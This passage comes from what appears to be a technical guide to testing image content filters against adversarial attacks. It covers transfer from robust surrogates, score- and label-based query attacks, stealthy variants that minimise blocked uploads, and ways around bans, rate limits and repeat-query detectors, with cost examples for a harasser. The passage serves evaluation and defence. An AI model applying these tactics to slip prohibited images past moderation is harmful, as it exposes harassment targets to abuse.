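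The researchers who ran the experiment agreed that models need to withstand far more than l_p perturbations, and welcomed the grey images as further evidence of useful features that people can't see. But they disagreed about how new the idea was, because they thought most researchers had regarded sensitivity to noise as a defect that would go away as models improved. If the sensitivity comes from features that make the model more accurate, there is no reason to expect better accuracy alone to remove it.

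The disagreement matters for testing. If the reply is right, a network may score well against bounded perturbations only because it now depends on different patterns, and an attacker who is free to submit a foggy picture would benefit.

### Directions that several models share

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how many different perturbations work on the same input. For small changes, the loss rises most when the attacker moves along the gradient. If a fraction α of that rise is enough to cause an error, the attacker can find about 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions that each raise the loss by that much, or 25 directions when α = 0.2.

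In tests on handwritten digits, they found an average of 44 such directions for a simple network, about 25 of which also fooled a deeper one. A random mixture of the directions fooled the original network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89%. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions. They found about 15 on one, and only about two transferred to the other, though random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time. The perturbations had an l_2 size of up to 5, roughly three times the average that Szegedy and colleagues needed, so these results provide little evidence about faint changes.

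The same study measured the distance between models' decision boundaries, the points where a model switches from one label to another. In the direction of an attack, a network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the original digit, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 beyond that. Adversarial training of the second network increased the gap to 0.63. Crossing both boundaries then takes an average move of 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27, so an attacker who is allowed to move the digit by 5 can go well past both, and the perturbation will usually transfer.

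The boundaries were also close together in directions that no attacker had chosen, such as the line from one digit to the nearest digit of another category. This suggests that close boundaries could also explain shared natural errors. If two models have nearly the same boundary, an ordinary image that falls just on the wrong side for one is likely to fall on the wrong side for the other.

Transfer is not inevitable, though. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of the digit data on which perturbations did not transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one, even though both models were accurate and easy to attack directly. At least for some tasks, then, it may be possible to defend a model against transferred attacks without making it fully robust to white-box attacks.

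### Robust models as surrogates

Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, yet Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that robust networks make good surrogates. They produced adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures and compared them with standard versions. In the main experiment, they computed perturbations on four small networks of each type and tested the perturbations on eight larger networks of each type, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

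| Surrogate | Accuracy of robust victims | Accuracy of standard victims |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks on robust victims were more successful when the surrogate was also robust, leaving the victims' accuracy 35 percentage points lower than with a standard surrogate. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on parts of an object that many models recognise, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while standard networks rely more on texture and background. Their evidence for this is mainly example heat maps.

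The robust networks were also not very robust to this attack, which allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, because their training used perturbations of at most 2/255. They classified only 50% to 72% of unaltered photographs correctly, so a large share of their errors under attack would have occurred anyway. This makes comparisons between robust and standard victims unreliable. Comparing the two surrogates against the same victims is more reliable, because the victims' errors on unaltered photographs are the same in both rows.

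In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used stricter rules, with one surrogate at a time and only images that all the compared classifiers got right before the attack. With perturbations limited to 16/255, a plain iterated attack computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary networks only 6.2% of the time. Under the same limit, the same attack computed on a robust Swin transformer fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time, so the difference came from the surrogate.

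At 4/255, robust surrogates were much less effective. Perturbations computed on one robust classifier fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average, and OPS, the strongest transfer attack tested, did no better than the plain attack. White-box attacks on the same robust classifiers succeeded 14.2% to 42.0% of the time. A shared architecture helped little when the training differed. Perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust one 0.4% of the time, and those made on the robust one fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

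An evaluator who allows visible changes, as the harasser's threat model does, should therefore include a robust surrogate. The case for including one is weaker when perturbations are faint. *PubDef* (2023) hints that attacks from robust surrogates may be easier to defend against. In the only three CIFAR-10 images it examined for this, their perturbations seemed to cluster in a few directions, so training on a few attacks might cover the rest.

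### Defences that fail together

Some defenders leave the classifier unchanged and add a purifier, a program that tries to remove perturbations from an image before it reaches the classifier. A purifier may blur the image, compress it, or use a diffusion model, which adds noise and then reconstructs a clean image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested eight purifiers, each with the same ordinary ResNet-50 as the classifier.

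An attack that ignored the purifiers succeeded 16% of the time on average. The team then computed perturbations through a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion model called DDIM, and submitted them to the other eight without further adjustment. These perturbations, limited to only 4/255, succeeded 79% of the time on average, ranging from 58.0% against the most resistant purifier to 96.2% against a simple blur. The purifiers caused errors on about 7% of unaltered images, so the attack caused most of the failures.

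All eight systems contained the same classifier, which the attacker knew completely. An attacker who also had to guess the classifier would probably do worse. But the shared classifier does not fully explain why the attacks transferred, because success also depended heavily on the surrogate purifier. Perturbations computed through a blurring filter fooled another blurring system every time, but fooled DiffPure, one of the diffusion systems, only 7.4% of the time. Perturbations computed through DDIM fooled DiffPure 63.6% of the time.

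The researchers found a similar pattern in systems that answer questions about pictures. They kept the language model fixed and changed only the image encoder. Perturbations made with one robust encoder, FARE, caused errors 11.6% of the time with another, SimCLIP, almost as often as attacking SimCLIP directly (12.8%). Perturbations made with the ordinary CLIP encoder caused no errors with either robust encoder.

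A defender who switches at random between several purifiers may therefore gain much less than one would expect from their number. Before relying on a combination, the evaluator should compute perturbations through each component in turn and count how many also defeat the others. Wang, Zheng and colleagues did not test transfer between different families, such as from an adversarially trained classifier to a purifier, so their results don't show whether mixing families would help.

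### One cause or two

Natural errors and perturbation errors could both come from patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people would not use. Networks trained on the same data would learn the same patterns, so they would make the same mistakes when a photograph happens to contain a misleading pattern or an attacker adds one. Different models' decision boundaries lie close together in both natural and adversarial directions, which supports this view.

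Natural errors and errors caused by perturbations do not seem to have a single cause, however, because reducing one does not always reduce the other. Adversarial training makes networks more resistant to perturbations but did not help ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. Models also differ in how often they share each kind of error. The ImageNet classifiers in the study by Mania and colleagues shared roughly 69% of their natural errors, whereas plain perturbations of 4/255 made on ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary networks only 2.8% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the perturbation test excluded every image that a network already got wrong, and shared errors are most likely on those images. Even so, much of what a plain attack exploits seems to be specific to the surrogate.

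The most plausible explanation is that natural errors and errors caused by perturbations share some causes. Misleading patterns in the data contribute to both and explain most of the transfer between models. Perturbations can also exploit weaknesses specific to one network's parameters, and some natural errors have other causes, such as small objects. An evaluator therefore can't use a low transfer rate for perturbations as evidence that natural errors won't transfer, or vice versa.

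A better test would change the features available in the training data and see whether the two kinds of sharing change together. Ilyas and colleagues have published their altered versions of CIFAR-10, so a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Train networks of several designs on the images that keep only robust features, and a second group on the control images made with an ordinary network.
2. Within each group, measure κ for every pair of networks on unaltered test images, after people have checked the labels.
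3. For the images that both networks in a pair classify correctly, compute perturbations on one network and count how many fool the other.
4. Divide that count by the number of successes in a white-box attack on the second network, because robust networks resist every attack better.

If the two kinds of error have one cause, pairs of models with a high κ should also have a high transfer rate, and both numbers should rise or fall together between the groups. If the transfer rate changes a lot while κ hardly changes, there are at least two causes.

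A variation on the relabelling experiment could identify the blind spots. A researcher would separate the perturbed images that fooled several other networks from those that fooled only the surrogate, give each image its target label, and train a new network on each set. If the perturbations that failed to transfer only exploit bugs in the surrogate's parameters, the network trained on them should do little better than guessing on ordinary images.

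## Testing an attacker who can query the classifier

When a perturbation fails to transfer, the attacker still learns that the filter blocked it. An attacker who can make many uploads can use the results to choose each new change, without a surrogate model. This helps someone who has to get one particular picture through, such as the harasser, provided the service allows enough failed uploads. How many uploads the attacker needs depends heavily on what the service returns after each one.

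### Attacks that use scores

Suppose a filter gives a picture a score of 0.900 for "prohibited". The attacker brightens one pixel by two steps, and the score falls to 0.896. The slope, −0.002 per step, estimates that pixel's part of the gradient. Measuring every brightness value of a 224 × 224 colour image this way would take 150,529 queries, including one for the original. Attackers therefore change all the pixels at once in a random direction r and measure the slope along it. With n random directions, the estimated gradient is

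g ≈ (1/n) Σ [(s(x + h·rᵢ) − s(x)) / h] · rᵢ,

where s is the score and h is a small step. The estimate is rough, but the attacker makes a new one after each move.

The Square Attack uses random search, trying random changes to square patches of the image instead of estimating the gradient. According to Suya and colleagues, gradient estimation works better for finding the smallest perturbation, while random search tends to work better within a fixed limit on perturbation size, especially an l_∞ limit. Random search is therefore a good first choice for an evaluator who has already chosen the limit ε.

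Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, ran the Square Attack on CIFAR-10 images until each attack succeeded. The attack needed an average of 63 queries against an ordinary network and 72 against an adversarially trained one. These counts are probably too low for a strict perturbation limit of 8/255. The adversarially trained network kept 51.59% accuracy against a white-box attack within that limit, so the Square Attack probably exceeded it to succeed in all 100 trials.

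### Attacks that use only labels

A small change to a blocked picture usually leaves its label the same, so the attacker learns little from it unless the picture is near the decision boundary. Label-based attacks therefore start with two pictures, the blocked one and a harmless one that the filter allows. If the attacker gradually blends one into the other, the label switches somewhere along the way. By repeatedly testing the midpoint and discarding half of the remaining range, the attacker can locate the switch to within a thousandth of the original range in ten queries (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

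The blend at that point gets through, but it may look nothing like the blocked picture. The attacker then looks for a direction in which the boundary lies closer to the blocked picture, and repeats the search until the remaining perturbation is small enough. The original Boundary Attack chooses directions at random and needs over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably. HopSkipJump tests many points around the current one and uses their labels to estimate the best direction. RayS moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, reverses the direction in one rectangle at a time, and keeps the reversals that bring the boundary closer.

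Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, measured how many queries these attacks need against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They also counted flagged queries, meaning those the classifier puts in the category the attacker wants to escape.

| Attack | Median perturbation reached | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | l_2 size of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
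| Boundary Attack | l_2 size of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | l_2 size of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | l_2 size of 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | l_∞ size of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | l_∞ size of 8/255 | 328 | 244 |

These are medians, so half of the images still needed a larger perturbation after that many queries.

### Why a blocked query costs more

The total is a fair measure of cost when the attacker pays the same fee for every query. A social network simply posts a harmless picture, but it may restrict or close the account of someone who uploads a prohibited one. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore calculate the cost of an attack as

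cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the price of any query and c_flagged is the extra price of a blocked one. At least half of the queries in every attack they measured were flagged, because the attacks keep testing both sides of the boundary.

An attacker can reduce the share of flagged queries by using the solution to an old puzzle, in which someone with a single egg must find the highest floor from which it can fall without breaking. They have to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, because the first break ends the search. Likewise, the attacker can start at the harmless picture and move towards the blocked one in small steps, stopping at the first refusal. With a thousand steps, this takes up to 1,000 queries, but only one is flagged. Repeatedly halving the range would take ten queries, with about five of them flagged. An attacker who accepts two flagged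 queries can take large steps until the first refusal and then small steps within the last large one, which reduces the maximum to about 63 queries (2 × √1,000).

The modified attacks reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. For RayS on ImageNet, a version that uses two step sizes and stops each search early reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.77 and unflagged queries by 8%.

The same team attacked a commercial detector of nude images, using 200 pictures. The plain version of RayS reached a median perturbation of 32/255 after 225 queries, 172 of them flagged. The stealthy version needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. The changes were noticeable, but the content remained recognisable, which is enough for the harasser. The detector was harder to fool than the research models, presumably because it accepted only whole brightness steps. Many published attacks rely on differences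 far smaller than one step, so an evaluator has to run them on real image files.

### A worked cost comparison

Suppose every upload costs the attacker 1 cent in time and bandwidth. A new account costs $14, and the network closes it after seven blocked uploads, so each blocked upload costs another $2.

| Attack | All uploads | Blocked uploads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 × $0.01 = $2.25 | 172 × $2 = $344 | $346.25 |
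| Stealthy RayS | 311 × $0.01 = $3.11 | 79 × $2 = $158 | $161.11 |

RayS makes fewer queries but costs more than twice as much as the other attack. It would be cheaper only if each blocked upload added less than about 0.9 cents. The other attack makes 86 more uploads at 1 cent each but has 93 fewer blocked, and 86 cents divided by 93 is about 0.9 cents.

Stealth can also be too expensive. The stealthy version of HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.56 but needed about 1,419 times as many unflagged ones. Based on the figures in the earlier table, it would make about 611 flagged queries and 1.13 million unflagged ones. At the same prices, the stealthy attack costs about $12,600, compared with about $1,900 for the original.

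### Choosing an attack for a given price ratio

*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) criticises the stealthy attacks for not counting unflagged queries. In its example from the social network X, an attacker makes a million unflagged posts for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged posts use up about 10 accounts. The unflagged posts require about 400 if the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches the daily limit of 2,400 posts, instead of waiting.

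The framework adapts an attack to how much a flagged query counts against the attacker relative to an unflagged one. The attacker tests a point closer to the harmless picture than the midpoint of the remaining range. If a flagged query counts as much as nine unflagged ones, that point is a tenth of the way from the harmless end. If both count equally, the method is ordinary halving, and if a flagged query counts infinitely more, it becomes the one-egg search. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, halving has a weighted query count about 2.5 times that of the adapted search. The framework also changes how attacks such as HopSkipJump estimate a direction. It moves the test points further into the allowed region, so that fewer are flagged, and gives the rarer flagged answers more weight.

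Salmani and colleagues report improvements of up to 40% in some settings. Their main results compare perturbation sizes at a fixed total cost, so an evaluator should not read this figure as a 40% reduction in cost. The gain also depends on how much more a flagged query costs than an unflagged one. When it cost 1,000 times as much, the full method reduced HopSkipJump's median l_2 perturbation size on one network from 23.72 to 12.28. When it cost twice as much, the method reduced the median only from 2.24 to 2.13. An evaluator who does not know the attacker's costs can report total and flagged queries separately, so that readers can apply their own cost estimates.

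### Rate limits and account bans

Unlike a ban for violations, a rate limit restricts all queries, not just flagged ones. But limits designed for ordinary users may not hinder an attacker. X's limit of 2,400 posts a day would allow all 311 queries of stealthy RayS in one day. A limit of 20 uploads a day would spread them over 16 days, which might be long enough to prevent an attack on a live broadcast but not one on an old photograph.

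Debenedetti and colleagues used Meta's published rules to estimate the effect of bans. Those rules restrict an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. If the attacker abandons each account after seven violations, RayS needs about 25 accounts and stealthy RayS about 12. If the network closes an account at the first violation, the numbers rise to 172 and 79. Even then, attackers can still use what they learned through earlier accounts. Bans therefore work best when new accounts are expensive or the network can link accounts that belong to the same person.

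Neither measure helps if the attacker holds a device that contains the classifier, such as a locked phone, because then only the limits built into the device apply.

### Detectors of repeated queries

Query attacks submit many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. *Blacklight* (2020) introduced a detector that reduces each query to a set of short fingerprints and looks for earlier queries that share many of them. An attack would have needed several thousand queries to succeed, but the detector often recognised it after a handful.

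Eykholt and colleagues tested the Blacklight detector with a memory of the last 50 queries. The Square Attack, which had always succeeded without a detector, fooled the ordinary network before being detected in 24 of 100 trials, and the adversarially trained network in 13. With a much simpler detector, which raised an alarm if two queries differed by less than 8/255 at every pixel, the attack succeeded in 34 trials against the ordinary network and 24 against the adversarially trained one.

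The attacker can respond by sending unrelated, harmless pictures between the real attempts until the previous attempt is no longer in the detector's memory. With enough of these pictures, the attack succeeded almost every time. If an attack needs 70 attempts and the attacker inserts 50 harmless pictures after each, the total is 3,570 queries. The detector doesn't flag the extra queries, so they do little to hinder the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues point out that the attacker must also guess how long the memory is. Guessing too low alerts the defender, while the only penalty for guessing too high is sending more pictures than necessary.

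An attacker can also spread the attempts over several accounts, so the detector has to compare queries from all users. On a service with a million uploads a day, a shared memory of 50 pictures would cover about four seconds. A longer memory raises the risk of false alarms. Eykholt and colleagues found no false alarms among 10,000 small photographs, 117,577 pictures of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands. However, these collections do not represent services where harmless queries are often similar. Many users may send the same popular picture, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera.

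The paper that introduced Blacklight reported that the detector was highly robust to attackers who adapt to it. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) contradicts this. It tested Blacklight and three other detectors against six adaptive attacks, and at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time against each detector. Changing the detectors' settings did not stop the attacks, which adapted again.

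*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) shows that testing a detector only against attacks that aren't adapted to it can be misleading. Blacklight, which detects attacks by matching the fingerprints of their queries, caught one competing attack 95% of the time and the others every time. But the paper's own label-based attack varied its queries randomly enough to avoid matching fingerprints. An evaluator should therefore include at least one attack designed to evade the detector, and count the additional queries it needs, because a detector that can be evaded may still make the attack slower and more expensive.

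Similarity detectors complement bans because the stealthy attacks avoid bans by submitting long series of nearly identical pictures, which these detectors can recognise. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test their attacks against such detectors.

### How stealthy the finished images are

An attack can stay within its query budget and still produce an image that fails in use. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested whether images from four score-based attacks survived JPEG compression, avoided an automatic detector and looked unaltered to people. One of the four was their own, ECLIPSE, which smooths the estimated gradient and uses a surrogate to choose which parts of the picture to change. They ran each attack on 150 pictures of cats, aiming to make a network label them as dogs.

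The automatic detector searched for unusual patterns in the image's spatial frequencies. The table gives its score, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. In a separate survey, 127 people rated how altered the pictures looked.

| Attack | Survived compression | Detector's score | Rated unaltered or only slightly altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 0.50 | 62.55% |
| SimBA | 2.00% | 0.63 | 27.23% |
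| SimBA-DCT | 1.33% | 0.73 | 82.34% |
| Square Attack | 15.33% | 0.96 | 8.94% |

After compression, 18.67% of ECLIPSE's attacks and 15.33% of the Square Attack's still succeeded, a difference of only five images. The paper's conclusion gives these rates as 89% and 27%, but those figures are the shares of images whose score for "dog" fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" exceeds 0.5, so even a small drop can undo its success. An attacker could continue until the score was higher. If the service compresses uploads before classifying them, the attacker could also use its answers to find changes that survive compression.

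ECLIPSE is less stealthy during the search, when it needed a median of 8,125 queries. Panebianco and colleagues did not test it against a detector of repeated queries. The survey matters less for the harasser, whose audience does not care whether the picture looks altered. The Square Attack's poor rating would be a serious problem for an attacker who has to fool a guard as well as a camera.

### Trying transfer first

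An attacker with surrogates can work as Hybrid-Square does, submitting a transferred perturbation first and querying further only if it fails. If a share t of these attempts succeeds and the query attack takes Q queries on average, the combined attack takes

1 + (1 − t) · Q.

The Square Attack alone averages 2,317 queries, while Hybrid-Square averages 117, which by this formula corresponds to a transfer rate of about 95%. At a transfer rate of 37.5%, the average would still be about 1,449. The formula assumes that the pictures left after the transfer step are no harder to attack than the rest, which is probably optimistic.

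Trying transfer first also reduces the number of accounts the attacker loses. Suppose the network closes an account at the first blocked upload and stealthy RayS needs 79 blocked uploads for each picture. With a 37.5% transfer rate, the attacker loses 0.625 × (1 + 79) = 50 accounts on average instead of 79. If transfer fails, the attacker can still use the surrogates to find a better starting point or more promising directions for the query attack, and can use the classifier's answers to improve the surrogates.

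### When to run this test

Testing starts with a search for natural errors if the attacker can choose the input. If a filter misses 2% of prohibited pictures, the troll loses 49 accounts on average before an unaltered picture gets through. With Stealthy RayS, the troll would lose 79 and still fail on about half of the pictures, so testing that attack would add little to the evaluation of this filter. If the filter missed only 0.5%, the troll would lose 199 accounts on average with unaltered pictures, so the query attack would be worth testing.

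When the attacker cannot choose the picture, the evaluator should try simple alterations and transfer attacks before the query test. If these get most pictures through within the attacker's budget, the filter has already failed. If they seldom work, the query test shows whether a more persistent attacker would do better.

The test is unnecessary when the attacker receives no answers from the classifier, but the evaluator has to confirm that none leak. Eykholt and colleagues describe how the email security company Proofpoint put its model's outputs in the headers of scanned messages. Researchers collected these outputs, trained a copy of the model and used it to design messages that evaded the original. An attacker can also infer answers indirectly. For example, if malware stops contacting its author, it has probably been caught.

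When the test is worthwhile, the evaluator should run it as follows:

1. Start from pictures that the filter blocks and that the cheaper attacks failed to get through.
2. Give the attack the same feedback an outsider would receive, and submit real image files.
3. Run the strongest attack for that feedback, as well as a version that minimises flagged queries.
4. Leave the rate limits, bans and detectors switched on, and include an attack that adapts to them.
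5. Report the share of pictures that got through at several budgets, with total queries, flagged queries and accounts lost.

If attackers can obtain a device that contains the model, the evaluator should repeat the test with the online protections switched off.

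## Measuring robustness to bounded perturbations and reading the score

Transfer and query tests measure what an outsider can do, whereas published robustness scores usually assume an attacker who knows the victim model completely but may change each input only within a fixed limit ε. To interpret a robust accuracy of 73.71%, an evaluator needs to know how researchers measure it and whether it helps predict accuracy against attackers who ignore the limit.

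### What robust accuracy measures

Let f(x) be the label that the model gives to an image x, and y the correct label. Robust accuracy is

RA(ε) = E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + δ) = y} ].

The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum makes an image count as 0 if any permitted change causes an error, and E averages the results over randomly drawn images. The score is therefore an average of worst cases. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it is not a worst-case guarantee.

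Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because a perturbation of zero is always allowed. As ε grows, robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall.

Carlini and colleagues describe another common measure, the average or median size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Robust accuracy and the median can both miss an improvement. Suppose the smallest successful perturbations for five images are 1, 2, 7, 9 and 30 brightness steps. With a limit of 8 steps, robust accuracy is 40%, and the median is 7. A defence that raises the first two values to 6 changes neither number, although it protects two images against very faint perturbations. Reporting robust accuracy at several values of ε would show the gain.

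### Upper and lower bounds

An evaluator can rarely calculate robust accuracy exactly, because a norm ball contains too many images to try them all. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) notes that an exact answer requires solving an NP-hard problem for every test image. No known method solves such problems efficiently in general.

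The share of images that survive an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. An image is certainly not robust if the attack finds an error, but a better attack might still find an error on some of the images that survive.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the model's answer for a particular image. One way to obtain it is to design a network whose scores can change only at a limited rate. Suppose the correct label's score leads the next highest by 3, and this lead can shrink by at most 6 per unit of l_2 distance. Then no perturbation of l_2 size below 3/6 = 0.5 can change the label. If the proof fails, the image may still be robust, because the lead often shrinks much more slowly than the limit allows. The share of images that are both certified and correctly classified is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

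Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack breaks 300 of them, and certificates cover 400 of the remaining 550. The true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%, because the other 150 images are neither broken nor certified. Some developers of certified models also run attacks. For example, *LipShiFT* (2025) presents a certifiably robust vision transformer and also reports its accuracy under attack.

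### The usual test

Most evaluations rely on attacks, and usually proceed as follows:

1. Fix the norm, the limit ε and the test images, and record clean accuracy.
2. Run iterated gradient attacks with many steps, several starting points and more than one loss.
3. Run AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes both white-box and black-box methods.
4. Study how the defence works and design an attack against it.
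5. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.

Results for one defended network on CIFAR-10 show why several attacks are necessary. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes this network in a comparison with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 86.36% |
| One-step sign method | 60.44% |
| Iterated attack, 20 steps | 52.70% |
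| Iterated attack, 100 steps | 51.07% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, 30 steps | 52.22% |
| Worst result for each image so far | 49.73% |
| AutoAttack | 48.10% |

The network is the same in every row, so only the tightness of the upper bound changes. Taking the worst result for each image gives a lower score than any single attack before AutoAttack, because different attacks break different images. The true robust accuracy may be lower than 48.10%.

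AutoAttack includes two iterated gradient attacks that adjust their own step size, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR. They use different losses because a defence can make one loss useless without making the model more robust. Suppose the correct label's score leads by 2, and a developer multiplies all the network's scores by 100. The ranking of the labels stays the same for every image, so the true robust accuracy does not change. But the lead is now 200, so every other label has a probability of at most about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, is then zero, and an attack that follows the gradient's sign never changes the image. The loss in APGD-DLR divides one difference between scores by another, so multiplying all the scores by 100 has no effect on it.

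Researchers call this problem gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues warn that running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because the attacks' designers tuned those settings against older defences. They want defenders to ask why a defence might stop the known attacks, and then adapt an attack to get around it. If the defence hides its gradients, for example, an attacker can estimate them from queries or choose another loss. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such adaptive attacks very limited in use.

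### The RobustBench leaders

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as a common test. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and aims to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model. In the project's March 2025 model list, as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, the leader on CIFAR-10 was a very large convolutional network by Bartoldson and colleagues, and the leader on ImageNet was MIMIR Swin-L, a vision transformer.

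| Test, with l_∞ limit | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The attacks caused errors on about 21% of the CIFAR-10 images that the leading model had classified correctly ((93.68 − 73.71) / 93.68), and on about 24% of such images for ImageNet. The perturbation limit for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10, so the scores do not show which task is closer to being solved.

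Small differences in rank mean little. The second-ranked ImageNet model had a robust accuracy of 59.56%, which was 0.12 points below the leader. That gap amounts to six images out of the 5,000 that the project's example command tests. Some of the top models are also closely related. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) excluded seven of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models because it needed models that were independent of two leading ones, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. The seven were these two, their smaller versions and three models built from them.

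The order can also depend on the attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) ranks another model, MeanSparse Swin-L, first on ImageNet, with a robust accuracy of 62.12% under AutoAttack. In the 2025 list, the same model is third with 58.92%. Its clean accuracy is 78.80% in both, so the gap is unlikely to come from different test images. The list's lower figure may come from a stronger attack, since RobustBench accepts such results. Anyone citing the top-ranked model should therefore give the attack and the date as well as the score.

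Apart from defences with proofs of robustness, RobustBench generally accepts only models that have usable gradients, are deterministic and don't run an optimisation for each input. These rules exclude many defences that merely obstruct gradient attacks, but they also exclude some purifiers and the randomised models that Goodfellow considered. Testing an excluded system requires an adaptive attack.

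A team that runs the test itself needs enough images to get a precise score. RobustBench's tutorial tests a model on 50 CIFAR-10 images. A simple iterated attack leaves 29 of them correctly classified, APGD-CE leaves 27, and adding APGD-DLR leaves 26, or 52%. On the full test set, the same model classifies 59.53% of images correctly under the complete AutoAttack. The tutorial's figure is lower, even though its attack is weaker, because a sample of 50 images has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

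### Signs of a bad evaluation

A stronger attacker can always imitate a weaker one, so under an ideal test the stronger attacker would never do worse. Gilmer and colleagues call a violation of this rule hardness inversion. It usually means that the supposedly stronger attack got stuck. An evaluator can look for several forms of it:

- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack within the same limit. The white-box attacker could have submitted the black-box attacker's images.
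- A targeted attack succeeds more often than an untargeted one. Any image that receives the chosen wrong label also counts as an untargeted success.
- Success falls when ε grows. Every image inside the smaller ball is also inside the larger one.
- Random guesses cause more errors than a gradient search, as Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations and shifts.

When this happens, the evaluator should count an image as broken if any of the attacks broke it, and then repair the stronger attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated screening tool that compares white-box and black-box results, with a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between them. A smaller discrepancy can matter too, because if a black-box attack breaks even one image that the white-box attack did not, the white-box attack missed an error.

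Success should also approach 100% when ε becomes very large. At an l_∞ limit of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model must give this grey image a single label, so it can be right for at most one category. The CIFAR-10 test set has ten categories of equal size, so true robust accuracy at this limit cannot exceed 10%. If an attack leaves 30% accuracy, at least two-thirds of the images it failed on could have been attacked successfully, and an evaluator can detect this fault without knowing anything about the defence.

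These checks can only expose a bad evaluation. A test that passes them all may still have used attacks that are equally weak.

### Broken defences and later checks

By 2018, three studies by Carlini and Wagner, one of them with Athalye, had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than their developers had reported. A year later, Ford and colleagues wrote that they knew of only one defence whose reported robustness a third party had confirmed, the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues.

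The failures continued after 2018. RobustBench's leaderboard from late 2020 listed four published CIFAR-10 defences with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% and robust accuracies of 0% to 1.35%. Conferences had accepted two of the four in 2019 and 2020. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, cites a large study in which AutoAttack lowered almost all of the originally published robustness figures.

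Some reported results held up. The lea late-2020 leader had a reported robust accuracy of 65.87%, and AutoAttack gave 65.88%, so the developers' own attack was marginally stronger. Most networks near the top of the list are adversarially trained, and their improvement since then appears real but slow. The best CIFAR-10 score rose by about eight percentage points between the 2020 and 2025 lists. A new defence that claims a much larger jump needs especially careful checking.

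### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ordinary networks score 0% on these tests even though they classify most images correctly. Ford and colleagues argue that this score doesn't require very strange decision boundaries, because even a flat boundary that causes a few errors in random noise has to pass very close to the original image.

Suppose the evaluator adds Gaussian noise to an image by adding an independent random number to each of its n brightness values, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies. Assume also that the errors near the image form a half-space, meaning that every point on one side of a flat boundary is an error.

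Let d be the l_2 distance from the image to this boundary, and w the direction that leads straight to it, written as a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1. A noisy copy crosses the boundary only if the noise r moves it by more than d in that direction, so that w · r > d. The quantity w · r is a sum of independent normal numbers, and its variance is

σ²(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) = σ².

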